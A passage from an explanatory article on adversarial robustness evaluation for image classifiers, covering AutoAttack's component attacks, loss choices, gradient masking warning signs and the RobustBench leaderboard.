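The cross-entropy attack alone would have confirmed the published figures. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the change of loss, and targeting separate classes lowered accuracy by about another 7 points. On the second network, Square Attack lowered accuracy more than the cross-entropy attack did, without access to the gradients. This is a warning sign, because an attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the gradients of the cross-entropy loss must have been misleading.

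AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of the 49 networks without random components, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. Of its four attacks, the targeted gradient attack was the most reliable. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, whereas the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind. Croce and Hein still include the cross-entropy attack, partly because it worked best on defences that make random changes during classification.

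*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) combines losses in another way, by switching between them within a single run. The margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average, but cross-entropy sometimes worked better. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered measured accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining it with the scale-independent loss lowered accuracy by 1.39 points.

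AutoAttack also became the standard measure on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard then covered more than 120 models and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its accuracy. The best known estimate matters because a stronger attack may appear after a model joins the list.

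Researchers still use AutoAttack's components, including Square Attack in Tariolle and Yger's 2026 experiments. But a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses specific to a particular defence, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. For example, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-layer defence lost most of its measured robustness when Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the complete system.
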